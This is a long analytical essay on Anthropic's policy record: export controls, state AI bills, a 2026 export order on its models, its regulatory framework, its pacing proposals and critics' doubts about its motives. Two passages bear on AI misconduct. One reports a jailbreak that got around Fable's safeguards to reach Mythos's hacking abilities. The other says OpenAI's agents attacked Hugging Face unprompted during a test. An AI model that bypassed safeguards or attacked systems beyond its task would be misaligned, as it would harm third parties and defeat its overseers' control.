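Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (30 April 2025) summarised its formal comments on the rule. A buyer in the middle tier could get the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, because smugglers could place repeated orders just below it. It also asked for more enforcement money, and described smugglers who had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. But it suggested letting middle-tier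 countries with secure data centres buy more chips if they signed an agreement with the US government.

In the same April document, Anthropic wrote that companies like DeepSeek openly called chip restrictions their main constraint, and concluded that the controls worked. In January, Amodei had written that DeepSeek's success did not show that the controls had failed, because DeepSeek did not have far fewer resources than American companies. Both statements can be true if the shortage began to limit Chinese companies only as they tried to grow. But it is hard to think of anything DeepSeek could have done that Anthropic would have taken as evidence against the controls.

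In May, the administration instead withdrew the diffusion rule and agreed to sell AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* reported. It had begun to restrict the H20 in April but relented that summer. In July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the White House's new AI strategy but called strict export controls a crucial next step.

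Chhabra (2025), a member of Anthropic's staff, told a Senate committee on 2 December 2025 that Chinese companies were making up for their shortage of computing power by distilling American models, which let them stay "right on our heels". Anthropic offered this as a reason for more protection. The testimony also weakens the claim that access to chips determines who leads, because a company that can copy a rival's model needs fewer chips to keep up. Export controls then delay Chinese companies less than one would expect from counting chips.

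Later that month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a far better chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. Amodei attacked the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Finviz reported that in an essay published around the same time, he compared selling the Chinese Communist Party such chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and "bragging that the missile casings are made by Boeing". He also told Axios that cutting off chips would give the US "the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers properly.

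Amodei's comparison of selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea made headlines, but it doesn't fit his own position very well, because nuclear weapons have no civilian use. A year earlier, he had written that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of powerful AI in science and medicine. If he meant that, he was proposing to withhold something valuable from a great many people because of what their government might do with it. That may well be justified, but it is a harder choice than whether to arm North Korea.

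Anthropic continued to push for export controls in 2026 and published a policy paper on China in May. The Intercept (2026) juxtaposed Anthropic's language about democracy and authoritarian governments with two investments that Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund had made in the company that year.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to assess. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and export controls were among the main subjects. Several bills on chips were before Congress, but Axios didn't report which of them Anthropic had discussed. The June order placing export controls on Anthropic's own models came in the same quarter, so some of the lobbying may not have been about chips.

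### The claim about OpenAI's fundraising

The critic who tallied Anthropic's SB 1047 requests wrote that Anthropic argued for the diffusion rule on safety grounds but really wanted to stop OpenAI from getting investment from Saudi Arabia. The critic called this claim somewhat speculative and admitted that they had failed to confirm it with multiple independent sources.

The motive is believable. OpenAI was looking to the Gulf for money, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* noted that OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project had backing from a UAE-owned investment group. The rule would have limited how many chips Gulf countries could buy, making such partnerships less attractive to them.

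But the rule restricted chips and model weights, not investment, so a Saudi fund could still have bought shares in OpenAI. Anthropic also proposed a way for middle-tier countries to buy more chips, which would have been odd if it wanted to keep Gulf governments away from a competitor. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei said he opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power, the same reason Anthropic gave in public. The memo doesn't settle the matter, since a chief executive may give his staff a flattering account of his motives too.

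No document or named witness supports the claim, so it remains a rumour. The critic, to their credit, labelled it as one, but did not do the same with their accusation about the European code.

### What safety rules cost the lead

In his concession to opponents of safety laws, Amodei assumes that such laws would slow America down enough to matter. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in the safety community, tried to estimate the slowdown. His Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years.

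Alexander estimated what the laws, chiefly SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would cost AI companies. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, run on about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on similar work. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in total. He added another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to check where chips are. With these added costs, he calculated, America could still train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times.

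Alexander didn't convert the difference into time, but it can be estimated from his figures. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years, and the lead scales with the logarithm of the advantage, a fall from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days.

Alexander compared this with the effect of chip sales, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. With no smuggling, America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would be about ten. If the government approved a chip sale it was considering at the time, before the H200 decision, the ratio would fall to about two. He complained that people who warned that safety laws would make America lose the AI race often supported the sales, which would damage its lead far more.

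Alexander's assessment of the controls on their merits is about as good as any published, though its cost figures are rough and come partly from conversations. He would have reached the same estimate if Anthropic had opposed the controls. He also looked for opposing arguments, including the claim that Chinese engineers become more efficient under restrictions. He answered that Chinese models were no more efficient than American ones, and that people who believe scarcity is good for engineers should welcome much stricter safety rules at home.

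Alexander's estimate covers only disclosure, testing and audits, not rules that would make a company wait, and waiting was the whole point of the lead in Amodei's interview. Six months is thirty to sixty times the delay that Alexander's figures imply. The two men were not really disagreeing, because transparency rules barely reduce the lead, while a serious pause would use up a good part of it. Amodei could have said so, which would have helped the bills that Anthropic went on to support.

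### Whose lead is it?

Amodei spoke of what "we" could do with two years, meaning the US, but several competing American companies train the models.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American company is eight months ahead of its best Chinese rival and two months ahead of its best American one, and that stricter chip controls would add four months to its lead over the Chinese rival.

| Invented figures, in months | Before stricter controls | After |
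|---|---|---|
| Lead over the best Chinese company | 8 | 12 |
| Lead over the nearest American rival | 2 | 2 |
| Longest the leader can wait alone and not fall behind | 2 | 2 |
| Longest it can wait if its American rivals also wait | 8 | 12 |

The leader can spend two months on extra safety work before its American rival, which may be less careful, passes it. It can use the other six months of its lead over China only if its American rivals slow down too. Stricter controls add four months to the lead over China but don't extend the time that one careful company can take by itself. Even the larger figures are upper limits, because a country that used up its whole lead would end in the close race that Amodei feared most.

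He recognized part of this when he told ChinaTalk that Western companies could "all be brought under the same law", but that this was impossible between the US and China. However, the laws Anthropic supported in 2025 were SB 53 and a federal transparency standard, and neither would have required any delay. Anthropic did not support slowing the whole industry until 2026, and then only conditionally.

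The most serious weakness in the argument that a lead gives time for caution is that American companies can use that time only if they coordinate. For more than a year, Anthropic campaigned hard for export controls but hardly campaigned for coordination. The argument isn't wrong, since a country can't use a lead it doesn't have, but anyone who accepts it should regard chip controls as incomplete without coordination.

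### The treaty objection

Some people in the safety community want to end the AI race rather than have America win it more carefully. PauseAI, a campaign group that Alexander cites as the most extreme of its kind, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. It expects China to want such a treaty if the terms bind everyone and other countries can enforce them.

Someone who wanted a treaty to slow AI development would have reason to dislike Amodei's essay. He hoped for a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for America and its allies. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to spend more on chips and little reason to believe that an American offer to slow down was sincere. American politicians who read it might conclude that any delay helps China. On this view, the essay did harm even if export controls were sound policy, because it made a treaty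 less likely and gave both governments a reason to hurry.

The forum writer alesziegler wrote in *alesziegler's quick takes* that people whose judgment they respected considered the H200 sales very bad for humanity, but that these people's arguments "just don't make sense". The writer thought the case for the controls was stronger if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was at least a century away than if it might be close. ICLE reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the controls make most sense if transformative AI is close.

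The two are probably worried about different things. If the danger is what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI, the controls are most useful when such AI is near and China has no time to build its own chips. Which country builds the AI matters much less if the danger is that nobody can control it, and the controls then help only if whoever is ahead uses the extra time to be careful. Amodei has both worries, which is why he could make one argument in the essay and another in the interview, but readers who share only one worry will find half of his case irrelevant.

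The objection applies more to Amodei's language than to the controls. A government can restrict chip sales and still offer a treaty, and it may get a better one if the other side is behind. It is also unclear whether selling chips would calm the race. Some people argue that a modest American lead would keep China from panicking and spending even more on its own chips. Alexander replied that China has long wanted to make its own chips, and would take the American ones while continuing to build factories. He also noted that Chinese officials are debating whether they can prioritize safety without losing to America. If so, what American leaders say about racing could strengthen either side of that debate, and comparing chip sales to arming North Korea is unlikely to help the cautious side.

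### Chips as something to inspect

A third reason to support the controls, which requires neither trust in American companies nor a wish to win, is that a treaty to limit AI would need a way to check that its members were complying. Inspectors can't easily tell what software a company is writing, but they can more easily count large numbers of advanced chips, because few companies make them and the buildings that house them are enormous and use a lot of electricity.

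Alexander wrote that safety advocates were pushing for tags on chips that would let governments track the chips' location and use. The tags would help monitor any future pause and, in the meantime, make smuggling much harder. Members of Congress proposed legislation on location checks in 2025, and the Center for AI Safety covered it in the same newsletter that reported the end of the diffusion rule.

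A supporter of a treaty can therefore welcome a bill on chip location and still dislike nearly everything Amodei has said about China. But keeping a lead and verifying a treaty sometimes require different checks. To keep its lead, the US only needs to know that no chips are going to China, whereas verifying a treaty would also require letting China check American data centres. It would be odd to expect that from a government whose stated aim is to stay ahead.

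Anthropic's three requests in April 2025 did not include location tags, although it wanted more money for enforcement and agreements to prevent smuggling. People who support the controls to make computing power verifiable therefore agree with Anthropic about restricting sales, but for their own reasons and with somewhat different demands. Their support for chip controls does not amount to approval of Anthropic.

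### The order against Anthropic's own models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic itself. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department sent the company an "is-informed letter", a notice that particular exports need a licence. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented.

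Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model and was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic complied by switching both off for all customers, including Americans.

The order followed a report that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that would give a user Mythos's abilities. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, as the source of the report. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

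On 27 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American operators of critical infrastructure. The whole order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reported that Anthropic had by then promised to add new filters against harmful hacking requests and give the government early access to its models for testing. Anthropic also promised to share what it learned about jailbreaks and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate how severe jailbreaks are.

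Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the June export order on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had warned about the dangers of advanced AI far more than OpenAI had. The criticism has some merit, and Anthropic's support for the diffusion rule strengthens it, because that rule already treated model weights as something the government could stop a company from exporting. But the diffusion rule was public and applied to every company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not disclosed the June order, so outsiders could not check its reasoning. And if companies learn that candour about risk leads to a ban, they will be less candid, which safety critics especially should not want.

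One business told Axios for *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, expected customers to worry that the government would cut off future models from OpenAI and Google as well. The White House soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

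*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, by a former leader of the research team Google Brain, blamed Anthropic as well as the government, because Anthropic had barred developers from using Fable to build competing models and so had shown that it too could decide what other people did with AI. The piece proposed open models that nobody can switch off as the remedy. Many safety critics would find that alarming, since nobody could withdraw such a model if it proved dangerous.

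Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk he thought the administration had "fundamentally changed its policy on AI" over the previous few months. Officials who had dismissed safety worries as overreaction had decided, apparently within a day, that the world's most powerful model was too dangerous to leave on sale.

That change could please people who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but export law is a poor tool for this. Its restrictions depend on who receives a product and where, not on whether the product is safe. The letter required a licence only for foreigners, though an American criminal with a working jailbreak could do as much damage as a foreign one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. The letter also did the opposite of what chip controls are meant to do, since it held back one American company for 18 days without slowing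 any Chinese one. It also reduced whatever lead Anthropic had over its American rivals.

EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quoted a statement in which Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress had not passed such a law, and Anthropic's transparency proposals of the previous summer had not asked Congress for one.

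## The 2026 proposals for audits, power to block models and slower development

On 10 June 2026, two days before the export order, Anthropic publicly proposed roughly the kind of law its statement described. Safety critics had long complained that the company backed only transparency rules, which was largely true in 2025. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the federal standard Amodei had proposed all let companies decide how safe a model had to be.

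In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the proposal, Amodei argued that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". He had supported transparency as a way to gather evidence for better rules, and he thought that evidence now existed, especially from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed security experts.

He still thought detailed rules would have come too early in 2024, as Anthropic had argued. His new example was the company's own RSP, where minor requirements can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks aren't listed at all. Such problems are harder to fix in a law than in a company's policy.

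Amodei's account of the years in between is less convincing. He wrote that transparency laws, chip controls and data on jobs "felt like all that was possible". But both houses of California's legislature had passed SB 1047, and Anthropic could have asked the governor to sign it. He also listed the RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass, without mentioning that Clark had publicly criticized it.

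### What the Advanced AI Framework proposes

Anthropic's (2026) proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a well-funded company with almost no revenue, which California treats as a small developer.

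These companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable model, and a risk report every six months. They would also have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which neither California nor New York requires.

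Each developer would also have to begin working with at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the company's most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. It would then publish a review of whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

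The government's power to block a model would be based on these reviews. An agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

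That goes far beyond transparency, but Anthropic presented the blocking power as a set of "possible approaches" for legislators to mix and match. Its firm recommendations were narrower: a ban on false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and fines for missing evaluations, safety frameworks or incident reports. It said there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, but a legislature could claim to meet that goal with fines alone.

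One of the optional safeguards would also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If a qualified evaluator with proper access wrongly declared a model safe, the agency would have to accept that conclusion. There are good reasons to limit an official's discretion, but this limit makes the choice of evaluator very important.

Amodei compared his plan to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison makes the framework sound stricter than it is, because an airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it. Anthropic's framework requires regular evaluations but doesn't say that the evaluator must finish before a model's release, so the proposed power is closer to ordering a recall.

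Anthropic still held that Congress should preempt state law only with a rigorous federal regime, and it added limits on that preemption. Federal law should override state law only on specific functions, such as testing and the licensing of evaluators, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor. A company that complied with the federal law could still be sued under state law.

### How far Anthropic moved from its position on SB 1047

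The table compares the framework with what Anthropic wanted in its two letters about SB 1047.

| Subject | Anthropic's position in 2024 | Framework of June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State action before harm | Only for a missing plan, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Fines for missing evaluations, plans or incident reports; options for blocking dangerous models | Large |
| Who judges the safety plan | The company, then the courts after a catastrophe | An outside evaluator, in public | Large |
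| Regulator | No Frontier Model Division | An agency that reviews the law's coverage every year and may write rules | Reversed |
| Government rules for auditors | Worried that they would bind private auditors | Official standards for evaluators, perhaps with licenses | Reversed |
| Contractors who report dangers | No whistleblower duties involving them | Internal reporting channels open to them | Reversed |
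| Yearly certificate of compliance | No criminal penalties | Civil penalties for misrepresentation | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | None |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Opposed | Not among the developers' duties | None |
| Liability for a catastrophe | The main deterrent | Existing state liability stays, with nothing added | Less emphasis |

The first two rows matter most. In August 2024 Amodei worried that the attorney general could get a court order before any harm occurred. In 2026 Anthropic proposed to Congress that an agency could go to court for much the same purpose, provided an assessment had already found the danger. The agency would be as inexperienced as the one Anthropic had opposed in 2024, though it could rely on evaluators who had been inside the companies.

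SB 1047 was still stricter in one important respect, because it banned the release of unreasonably risky models regardless of what any evaluator concluded, while the framework has no such general ban.

Developers would have to follow their published safety frameworks, but Anthropic's list of civil penalties surprisingly omits failure to do so, even though SB 53 makes that failure punishable by a fine. A company that broke its own framework might therefore avoid a penalty if it admitted the breach, but would face one if it falsely certified that it had complied.

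The claim that Anthropic supported only transparency was therefore out of date by the summer of 2026. Critics could fairly say that the company was less definite about the strongest parts of its proposal than about the rest. This proved important in October, when a draft bill leaked and Bores judged it weaker than the framework.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's SB 315 gave Anthropic a chance to support a bill with compulsory audits. It largely follows the California and New York laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identified the audits as the most significant difference. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of the report. Employees can also report dangers through the attorney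 general's workplace hotline.

The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House unanimously, and Anthropic and OpenAI both praised it, according to WAND's *AI regulation*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described fierce lobbying against the bill by the rest of the technology industry. The center also wrote that New York had once passed a similar audit requirement and later removed it, but the New York bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 contained no audit requirement.

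Safety advocates thought SB 315 was strong by American standards. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, told WIRED that AI companies "grade their own homework" and that the Illinois bill would bring in someone else to check it. WIRED ran the headline *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

An Illinois auditor, however, checks whether a company has kept its own safety commitments, so a company with weak commitments can pass easily. Anthropic asked Congress for more than this. The evaluator in its framework would have to say whether the remaining risk was acceptable, or at least whether the company had described it honestly.

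Anthropic's support for Illinois's SB 315 deserves more credit than its endorsement of California's SB 53, because SB 315 contains the outside check that California dropped while Anthropic said nothing in public. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reported that Anthropic negotiated amendments to SB 315, along with Senate Republicans and the Secure AI Project, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's amendments strengthened or weakened the bill.

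Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who had asked Newsom the year before for a way around California's rules, told WIRED that his company, too, now wanted a series of similar state laws. Three months after Pritzker signed SB 315, Anthropic was circulating draft federal legislation that would have overridden it.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic reduced its own voluntary commitments while it was asking governments to take more power over AI companies. In February 2026 it replaced its RSP with a third version. In earlier versions, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer's article on the change was headlined "The end of voluntary pauses".

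The case for the change is that a careful company that stops alone soon loses its lead to a less careful rival. The case against it is that companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so a pledge that lapses then gives no protection when people most need it.

The strength of the promise to pause depends on what counts as a significant lead. Amodei later said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The new policy might still require a pause if a lead of a few months counts as significant. Otherwise, the condition will almost never be met, and the promise will require almost nothing.

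The old pledge had value even if nobody expected Anthropic to honor it in every circumstance. Employees, investors and rivals knew in advance what the company had said it would do, and breaking the pledge would have been embarrassing. It would be much harder to show that Anthropic had broken a pledge with a condition that the company interprets for itself.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the work of building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

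He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models misbehave in instructive ways, so he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

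Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
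3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

In September, Anthropic committed itself only to the first proposal, letting outside evaluators embedded in the company watch how fast it was developing AI. It made slowing down depend on other companies and governments. Embedded evaluators are valuable because without them nobody could trust a company's claim to be slowing down, but they don't slow development themselves.

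Those conditions looked hard to meet. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a slower pace, and Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. But Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump and China had both rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* newspaper had called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Alberto concluded that a slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

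Amodei blamed part of the difficulty on antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and wanted the government to grant waivers. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quoted Altman's reply that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a new law. Altman was right that each company can slow its own work without an agreement, although his remark was mostly about giving the public confidence in AI safety.

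In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. That question is fair for the voluntary steps but less fair to Amodei's essay as a whole, because he also called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

The most demanding critics thought no version of pacing would be enough. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express for *The AI safety debate* that the world needed "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on frontier development. Someone with that view would object to the goal of Amodei's plan, which embedded evaluators don't change.

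### The delay of November 2026

Critics objected that the draft federal bill did nothing to slow development. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Anthony Cimino replied that the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy language.

The company had an outline six weeks later, on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements that a federal law should contain. The first three were compulsory outside testing, embedded evaluators, and risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally. The government would be able to block training and internal use as well as releases, which goes further than the June framework.

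The other two proposals would slow development. One would require a company that develops a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Under the other, the government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei also announced voluntary steps. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and would try a 14-day waiting period. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

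WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei considered six weeks "substantial" in an industry where leads are short. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how long each of these steps would delay certain milestones. The table gives his median estimates.

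| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period at Anthropic, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspected this was slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. All of these estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty. The last one also measures only time, so the delay may be more valuable than it appears if Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its systems.

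Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company may lose a good part of its lead in a six-week delay that gives the world very little extra time. This is a strong argument for rules that bind everyone, and Amodei made it himself.

The November delay weakens the claim that Anthropic would slow down only under conditions that would never be met, because Anthropic delayed a major training run without an antitrust waiver, a federal law or an agreement with China. But the company chose how long the delay would last and can end it when it likes. The old RSP at least specified in advance when the company would have to stop.

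Embedded evaluation has produced some bad news for Anthropic. After the company invited METR to examine its internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei was therefore asking the industry to slow down while his own company was accelerating. The public knows about this acceleration partly because Anthropic gave METR access.

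### What safety critics thought was still missing

Lifland supported the first three elements and called the waiting period promising, but thought the plan did not go far enough overall. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for a decision on whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities. Such decisions are bound to be contested because the science of assessing risk is immature. A limit on computing power should be easier to check.

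Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks can become "very small", and that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks many years of slower development are necessary. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Domestic rules might be enough on Amodei's timeline, but they can't be on Lifland's.

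Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. He was much less impressed by the strategy behind Amodei's essay, which is for Anthropic to set a good example and pull its rivals up to its own standard. He thought that standard was still "woefully inadequate", and that by competing at the frontier Anthropic also pushed its rivals to race faster.

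Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) acknowledged that Amodei had proposed more detailed limits than OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. It also quoted Representative Greg Casar, who wrote that "blog posts are nice" but "laws are better." Casar, a Texas Democrat, has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI.

Amodei responded to demands for a pause by saying that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. This promise is broader than the one in the February policy because it doesn't mention competitors' progress, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. The embedded evaluators can tell the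 public if they disagree, but they can't make the company stop.

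## Arguments about Anthropic's motives

Amodei's promise to stop if companies can't build powerful AI safely depends entirely on the honesty and judgment of the people who would have to keep it. Critics who doubt the promise often judge Anthropic by its positions on legislation, such as its lukewarm August letter on SB 1047.

A verdict on Anthropic's motives can help someone decide whether to work there, even though it doesn't show what a bill would do. But a policy position is evidence about a company's motives only if a company with different motives would have been less likely to take it. The verdict also has to be specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong.

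### The case that Anthropic is untrustworthy

Mikhail Samin, the critic who tallied Anthropic's requests on SB 1047, made the fullest case in a long forum post on 28 November 2025. Samin, who runs two small non-profits that work on AI governance, called Anthropic untrustworthy and asked its staff to press for stronger governance or seriously consider giving up work on making models more capable.

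Much of the post is not about legislation. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. A well-known blogger described a similar conversation in October 2022, after which he understood that Anthropic would build strong models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its peers on most common tests. Some employees later said that holding back had never been an explicit commitment.

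Samin also described severance agreements that barred former employees from criticizing Anthropic and from revealing that restriction. In July 2024, after someone outside the company made the practice public, a co-founder said Anthropic was removing such terms and that some agreements had been "unclear". A former employee replied that his agreement had been very explicit.

The evidence for these claims varies a great deal.

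| Claim in the post | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| Amodei gave investors the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier | Accounts from Moskovitz and the blogger; a second investor's impression, from an unnamed source |
| Anthropic dropped commitments from its RSP without announcing it | Successive published versions of the policy |
| Severance agreements hid a ban on criticism | A former employee's public statement and the co-founder's partial admission |
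| Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047 | Its own letter |
| Only pressure from staff made it behave better than its rivals over SB 1047 | Unnamed sources |
| It opposed customer checks by cloud providers for Amazon's sake | An inference from Amazon's interest in the matter |
| It lobbied privately for preemption and against Europe's rules | Unnamed sources |

Readers can check most of the first four claims, which are mostly about what Anthropic promised, wrote or signed, but almost nothing in the last three, which are about why it lobbied as it did and what it did in private. Samin said that he withheld names to protect his sources, that he had seen supporting documents in some cases, and that he had left out some information he couldn't confirm. Those are reasonable precautions, but he didn't say which claims the documents supported.

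Samin's post originally attributed a quotation to an Anthropic employee about staying near the front of the field but not at it. A reader pointed out that the words were another person's summary, from memory, of what the employee had told him. Samin removed the quotation and apologized.

Samin's most serious omission is SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed more than eleven weeks before his post. The post therefore doesn't show how he judged the endorsement, but the omission weakens two of his arguments. In one, he wrote that Anthropic was no longer really asking the government to regulate all the AI companies, even though it had just endorsed a law that did so, if lightly.

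Samin wrote that whenever Anthropic's leaders changed their minds, they moved towards less responsibility. People who are honestly learning should sometimes move the other way, he argued, so the pattern suggests that the leaders change their views for convenience. The logic is good, but it needs a complete list of the changes, because any series looks one-directional if the exceptions are left out. Samin omitted SB 53 and the signing of the European code, and he mentioned Amodei's essay on the moratorium only to criticize it.

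He could have answered that SB 53 placed little burden on Anthropic. He had asked why the company opposed rules that would slow everyone down, and SB 53 doesn't slow anyone down. That answer would have made his argument somewhat weaker but much harder to dismiss.

### What Anthropic's staff replied

An employee on Anthropic's alignment team wrote that he had a lot of private information pointing in very different directions, and that several of the claims came from people he knew had lied about the company. Asked about SB 1047, he called the claim that Anthropic had watered the bill down "complicated". He denied that Anthropic had tried to kill the bill or that it had behaved better than its rivals only because of its staff. He argued that the company had been trying to turn a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could.

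He offered no documents either. Another reader complained that without details, such comments only asked people to defer to his judgment. Samin's sources and the employee's knowledge are both undisclosed, so the public has no good way to choose between their accounts of what drove the lobbying over SB 1047.

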